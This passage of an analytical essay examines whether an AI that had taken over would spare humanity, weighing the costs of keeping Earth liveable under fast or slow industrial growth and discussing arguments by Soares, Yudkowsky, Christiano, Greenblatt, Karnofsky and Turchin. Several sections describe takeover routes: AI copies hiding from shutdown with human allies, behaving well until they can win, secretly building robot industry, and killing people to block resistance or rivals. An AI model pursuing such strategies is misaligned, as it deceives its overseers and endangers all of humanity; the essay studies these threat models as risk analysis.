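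The story's most important assumptions are about politics. Governments give robots property and votes but never reserve land for food or limit pollution to levels that people can survive. Almost everyone has to buy food but has nothing to sell. Hardly anyone still owns robots or enough land to live on, and the robots no longer depend on people for anything. Some of these conditions resemble gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people they no longer need. But Critch and Tsimerman also have the robots pledge their earnings to charity, and never explain why the robots' causes don't include feeding starving people.

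The killing of protesters fits poorly with the scenario's "unintentional" label. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, an omnicide counts as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even some of the victims. Their scenario stays in the unintentional category because hunger kills most people, but the robots still use deliberate force to keep the land. That force seems hard to avoid, because billions of hungry people would try to take fields back, and the industry would have to stop them to keep its solar panels.

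A law that reserved enough farmland to feed everyone would take little land from the robots. Even if yields were half of America's and everyone received twice the minimum ration, the farmland would cover about 4 per cent of the world's land. People would have to pass the law while they still had the votes, and be able to enforce it afterwards.

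## Would an indifferent AI spare the Earth?

A few per cent of the world's land could feed everyone, and an AI able to take the rest of the planet might one day own far more than the Earth. Some people find this reassuring because the share people need seems too small to be worth taking. Others reply that an indifferent AI has no reason to leave even a small share. Both sides usually imagine an AI that converts matter quickly, and both arguments change if conversion takes years.

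### A gap in the shell

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI that didn't care about people could both mine asteroids and destroy life on Earth. The Sun has far more energy than the biosphere, but an agent that can harvest the Sun will also harvest the biosphere if it gets more energy out than it puts in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point about solar panels in the asteroid belt.

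Soares adds that an AI could kill people without touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze.

The AI could prevent this by leaving a gap in the collectors. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that it would give up about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, the fraction that reaches the Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to you, because being able to spare the money doesn't make him want to give it away. Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to save people either, since an AI could probably get more from the sunlight than from anything they could offer in return.

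This reasoning is sound for an agent with no concern at all for people, but it applies to a very late stage of expansion. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use today, so an industry would have to double 44 times to use it all. On the earlier estimates, solar panels would cover almost all the land after eight doublings, and waste heat would endanger people before the tenth. If each doubling took two years, the sphere would be finished nearly 70 years after the Earth became unliveable.

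Another part of Soares's essay does depend on molecular nanotechnology or something close to it. He answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that nobody can yet rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He says an AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into better trading partners. Ordinary machines could convert almost none of a person's matter this way.

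His other example doesn't depend on such technology. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, although nobody was turning horses into cars. Their owners had less reason to feed and breed animals they no longer needed for work. People who could no longer sell their work might be in a similar position.

### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's essay that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth liveable would slow it by what he thought was "more like a month than a year". He considered the by-products of rapid industrialisation a much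 more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

If sparing people takes so few resources, a very weak preference could determine whether an AI does it. One trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100. Christiano points out that human societies would spend much more than that on many minor concerns, including the good treatment of fictional characters. An AI that cared this little about people might still let them live. A faint dislike of people could likewise lead it to kill them.

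An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it expected something in return. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for their survival, or suspect that it was living in a simulation whose makers would reward it for behaving well. Soares granted that a sale to aliens was plausible, but didn't think this was what people had in mind when they asked why an AI wouldn't just leave them alone.

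Greenblatt gave a fuller version of the case that an AI would spare people in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He agrees that a completely indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. But he expects keeping people alive to delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and to reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. He thinks an AI that had taken over would have about an 85 per cent chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive. After allowing for cases where a small motive isn't enough, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent.

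Keeping people alive also takes fewer resources than keeping the planet as it is. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

### How much is a slight concern worth?

Soares and Yudkowsky don't dispute that sparing the Earth would require an AI to give up little. Soares says his essay answers a narrower question about a completely indifferent AI. He also says that giving an AI even a tiny amount of lasting concern for people is almost as hard as making it fully safe. Even an AI with some concern might not preserve existing people. It might prefer an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

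A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about saving the Earth won't necessarily use a small share of its resources to do it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples, unless they like variety. If saving the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI still loses a hundred billion stars, which it may value more than the Earth.

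Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas he means a concern strong enough that the AI would give up a billionth of whatever it has. In his view, even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The objection still shows a gap in the argument, because an AI that adds up value across the universe would treat a billionth of its resources as an enormous amount, and the low percentage would make no difference to it. Theorem 3 of the formal model implies the same, because it compares the agent's concern for a region with the absolute gain from stripping it.

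Arnault is an awkward example for either side. According to a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, he has given around $100 million to charity, a share of his fortune more than a million times the Earth's share of sunlight, but he chose the causes. Another commenter imagined a future AI model explaining that if it gave people an Earth, all the earlier AI models would want one too.

How much an AI would gain from the matter people use also depends on its technology. A third commenter, in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, assumed that keeping one person in minimal comfort takes about eight tonnes of matter. The best computer that physics might allow, built from that much matter, could perform about 10<sup>39</sup> operations a second. By that reckoning, an AI that kept one person alive for a second would forgo as much computing as all existing computers could do in about three billion years.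 An AI limited to ordinary processors would gain almost nothing from the same eight tonnes, which would presumably be mostly soil, water and building materials. Without nanotechnology, an AI would therefore give up much less by leaving people alive.

### What happens to the price when conversion is slow

Slow conversion makes the matter in people's bodies and homes less valuable, but it may also mean that an AI has to give up much more to keep the planet liveable. Greenblatt's estimate of a month fits an industry that grows extremely fast. A slower industry would take longer to make up for any growth lost on Earth.

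Suppose an AI stops expanding on Earth at about 60 times the present economy, instead of a thousand times, to keep the planet liveable. Its industry in space then has to make up the four missing doublings. Suppose also that the resources within its reach dwindle over about ten billion years, as stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away. The table compares a patient AI, which cares only about what it eventually owns, with one that values any result 10 per cent more if it comes a year earlier. The figures are invented to show the pattern.

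| Doubling time | Delay from sparing people | Loss to a patient AI | Loss to an impatient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 weeks | 1 part in 130 billion | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 1 part in 10 billion | 9% |
| 2 years | 8 years | 1 part in 1.25 billion | 53% |

To spare people, the patient AI would have to give up about a hundred times more in the slow case than in the fast one, but still slightly less than a billionth of its resources. Christiano and Greenblatt's argument therefore still holds under slow conversion if the AI is willing to wait billions of years for its reward. The impatient AI would lose more than half of what it wants by sparing people, so a faint concern for them wouldn't be enough to make it do so.

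Greenblatt lists impatience among the exceptions to his argument. He adds that an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. Slow conversion strengthens this point, because an impatient AI would gain little from a takeover that benefits it only after 20 years of factory building.

Competition between AIs is another exception, and Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. AI systems as a group lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one of them can lose a large part of its share. In the example above, an AI that gives up four doublings while its rival continues ends up one-sixteenth of the rival's size, whether a doubling takes a week or two years. The two could agree to spare people and share the loss, or they could divide up the planet without giving its inhabitants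 a say. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight over resources short. Such a quick victory is less likely if AIs have to rely on ordinary factories.

### The Earth comes first

Both sides compare the Earth with what the AI might own in the distant future. An AI that has to build its industry from steel and concrete would spend its early decades with little besides the Earth. If it moved a thousandth of its industry into space and both parts grew at the same rate, the part in space would need ten doublings to become as large as the part on Earth was at the start. That takes ten weeks if industry doubles every week, and 20 years if it doubles every two years.

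During those 20 years, the land that people need is a noticeable share of what the AI could use. The estimate of 4 per cent of the world's land for food is nearly a hundred million times larger than Yudkowsky's fraction of the Sun's output, and people would also need breathable air and a mild climate. The alternatives Greenblatt mentions, which would use fewer resources, aren't available yet. Nobody can run a person as software, and a sealed shelter for eight billion people would be an immense construction project. With ordinary technology, the practical way to keep most people alive is to leave part of the Earth habitable.

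The same scarcity gives the AI a strong reason to preserve power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, for as long as it needs them.

### Who keeps the power on

An AI with molecular nanotechnology might not need people. In 2023 Alexey Turchin, a researcher on risks of human extinction, argued that this explains why nanotechnology is so prominent in stories where an AI kills everybody. The AI would need industry that could run without human workers, supply its own electricity, and be built before people noticed and responded. Microscopic self-copying machines would meet all these conditions, if they were possible.

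Ordinary robots don't easily meet these conditions. People would see the factories going up and could attack them before they were finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a limited number of data centres and a power grid run by people, who could cut off either. If progress was slow, other AI systems might also catch up.

Turchin nevertheless concluded that an AI could do without nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI gains control of one country, secretly builds a robot industry there, and attacks everyone else only once that industry can support it. He thought building the industry might take around a year, and that the main difficulty would be chip factories.

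A year looks far too short, since in Binder's model even a fully automated economy needs about four years for its first doubling. Turchin also says the hidden industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. An industry that large would need a comparable supply of energy and ore, and he concedes it might be hard to hide.

But an AI may not have to hide anything. One reply to Turchin was that companies would willingly buy robots and the data centres that robots maintain, and would help with whatever the machines couldn't yet do. The robot part of the economy could then openly outgrow the human part and use its money to buy land, political influence and security services. Being able to see a factory would help people respond only if they recognised it as a threat and were willing to close something profitable. Visibility would therefore protect them much better against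 a secret military build-up than against a law-abiding business.

### Winning without better technology

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, even if they were no cleverer than people and had no superior technology. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. He borrows estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposes that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job appears around 2036. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

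That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research ways to run each copy more cheaply, so their number might grow into the billions.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks so many capable systems would probably find human allies and property where they were safe from shutdown. Companies would do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy because it would be profitable. Hostile systems could behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as supporters of a revolution avoid hopeless attacks. He expects some warning signs but doubts people would act on them in time.

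This removes one reason for thinking that the danger depends on nanotechnology, but the copies would still be unable to do physical work themselves. Hundreds of millions of them could quickly design a copper mine, but they would need robots or people to dig it. If they turned against people before the robots were ready, they would lose the miners and electricians who kept their computers running. Karnofsky's argument therefore fits a conflict after a long build-up better than a sudden one.

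He also sets aside the question of motive. He supposes that people have, "for some weird reason", built AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks who would win. He thinks having many different AI systems wouldn't help if they joined forces against people. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running series of notes, Barnett, a critic of AI risk arguments, doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks AI systems with goals unlike ours would mostly try to get what they want from within society. The two writers could agree about how strong the systems would be, since they disagree mainly about whose side each system would be on.

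### From side effect to attack

Incidental and deliberate destruction require different arguments. The builders of the Balbina dam destroyed wildlife incidentally, because they only wanted electricity. An AI that kills people to stop them from resisting acts deliberately, even if it bears them no ill will, because it intends their deaths or helplessness. An AI may be equally indifferent to people's welfare in both cases.

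If an AI could convert the Earth's resources quickly, the argument for catastrophe would rely mostly on side effects. Factories that multiply in days could ruin the planet before anyone organised a response, so the AI would hardly have to consider opposition. Slow conversion would give people years to object, vote, refuse to work or use force, and the AI's industry could grow large enough to make the Earth unliveable only if something stopped them. An argument for catastrophe that relies on ordinary factories therefore has to explain why human resistance would fail, and the usefulness of land and energy doesn't explain that.

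Soares does offer a reason for an AI to attack people deliberately, which is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a dangerous rival. He thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them all. Slow conversion strengthens this motive because people would have years to build the rival. But they would need advanced chips and large data centres, and an AI that controlled those could prevent a rival without killing anyone.

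Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, argued that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the energy in that person's food. That may be true of very advanced computers. Today one high-end AI processor uses about 1,000 watts, roughly ten times as much as a human body. One such processor for every person alive would use about 8 terawatts, or two-fifths of the world's present energy supply. An AI running on today's hardware would have to watch people much less closely, and might therefore find them more worrying.

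An AI's slight concern for people offers them little protection once they threaten its plans. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its future resources to keep people alive. It might then accept the delay of keeping the Earth liveable. But if killing people raised its chance of securing those resources by one percentage point, the expected gain would be ten million times what it was willing to give up. Greenblatt accepts this, writing that extremely small motives are unlikely to prevent many deaths during a takeover.

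The same calculation can give an AI a reason to spare people. If attacking them lowered its chance of success by one percentage point, it would hold back even if it cared nothing for them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people fight very hard against being taken apart, and that an AI that did so might frighten other AIs. The gain would be tiny by comparison, since almost identical raw materials are available elsewhere. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could win before anyone fought back. If the AI lacked that technology, they would need another reason to expect an easy victory.

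Historical coups provide some evidence, although people interpret it differently. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt observed that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because mass killing rarely helps the plotters. Others replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, and that an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt thought some of the lesson would still apply, because killing large numbers of people early on could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that was quietly gaining power could just continue.

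Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takes over, there is about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of all people die. He attributes a good part of those deaths to the struggle for power. These figures are judgements, and his have changed a lot. In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and he later edited this to about 20 per cent.

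A deliberate attack makes most sense for an AI that can manage without people but that people could still threaten. A weaker AI that still needs human miners and power workers would damage its own supplies by killing them. An AI so strong that people can't seriously inconvenience it would gain almost nothing by killing them, and slight concern for them might again be enough to save them. With fast nanotechnology, an AI might pass through the middle stage in days, whereas with ordinary factories it could take years.
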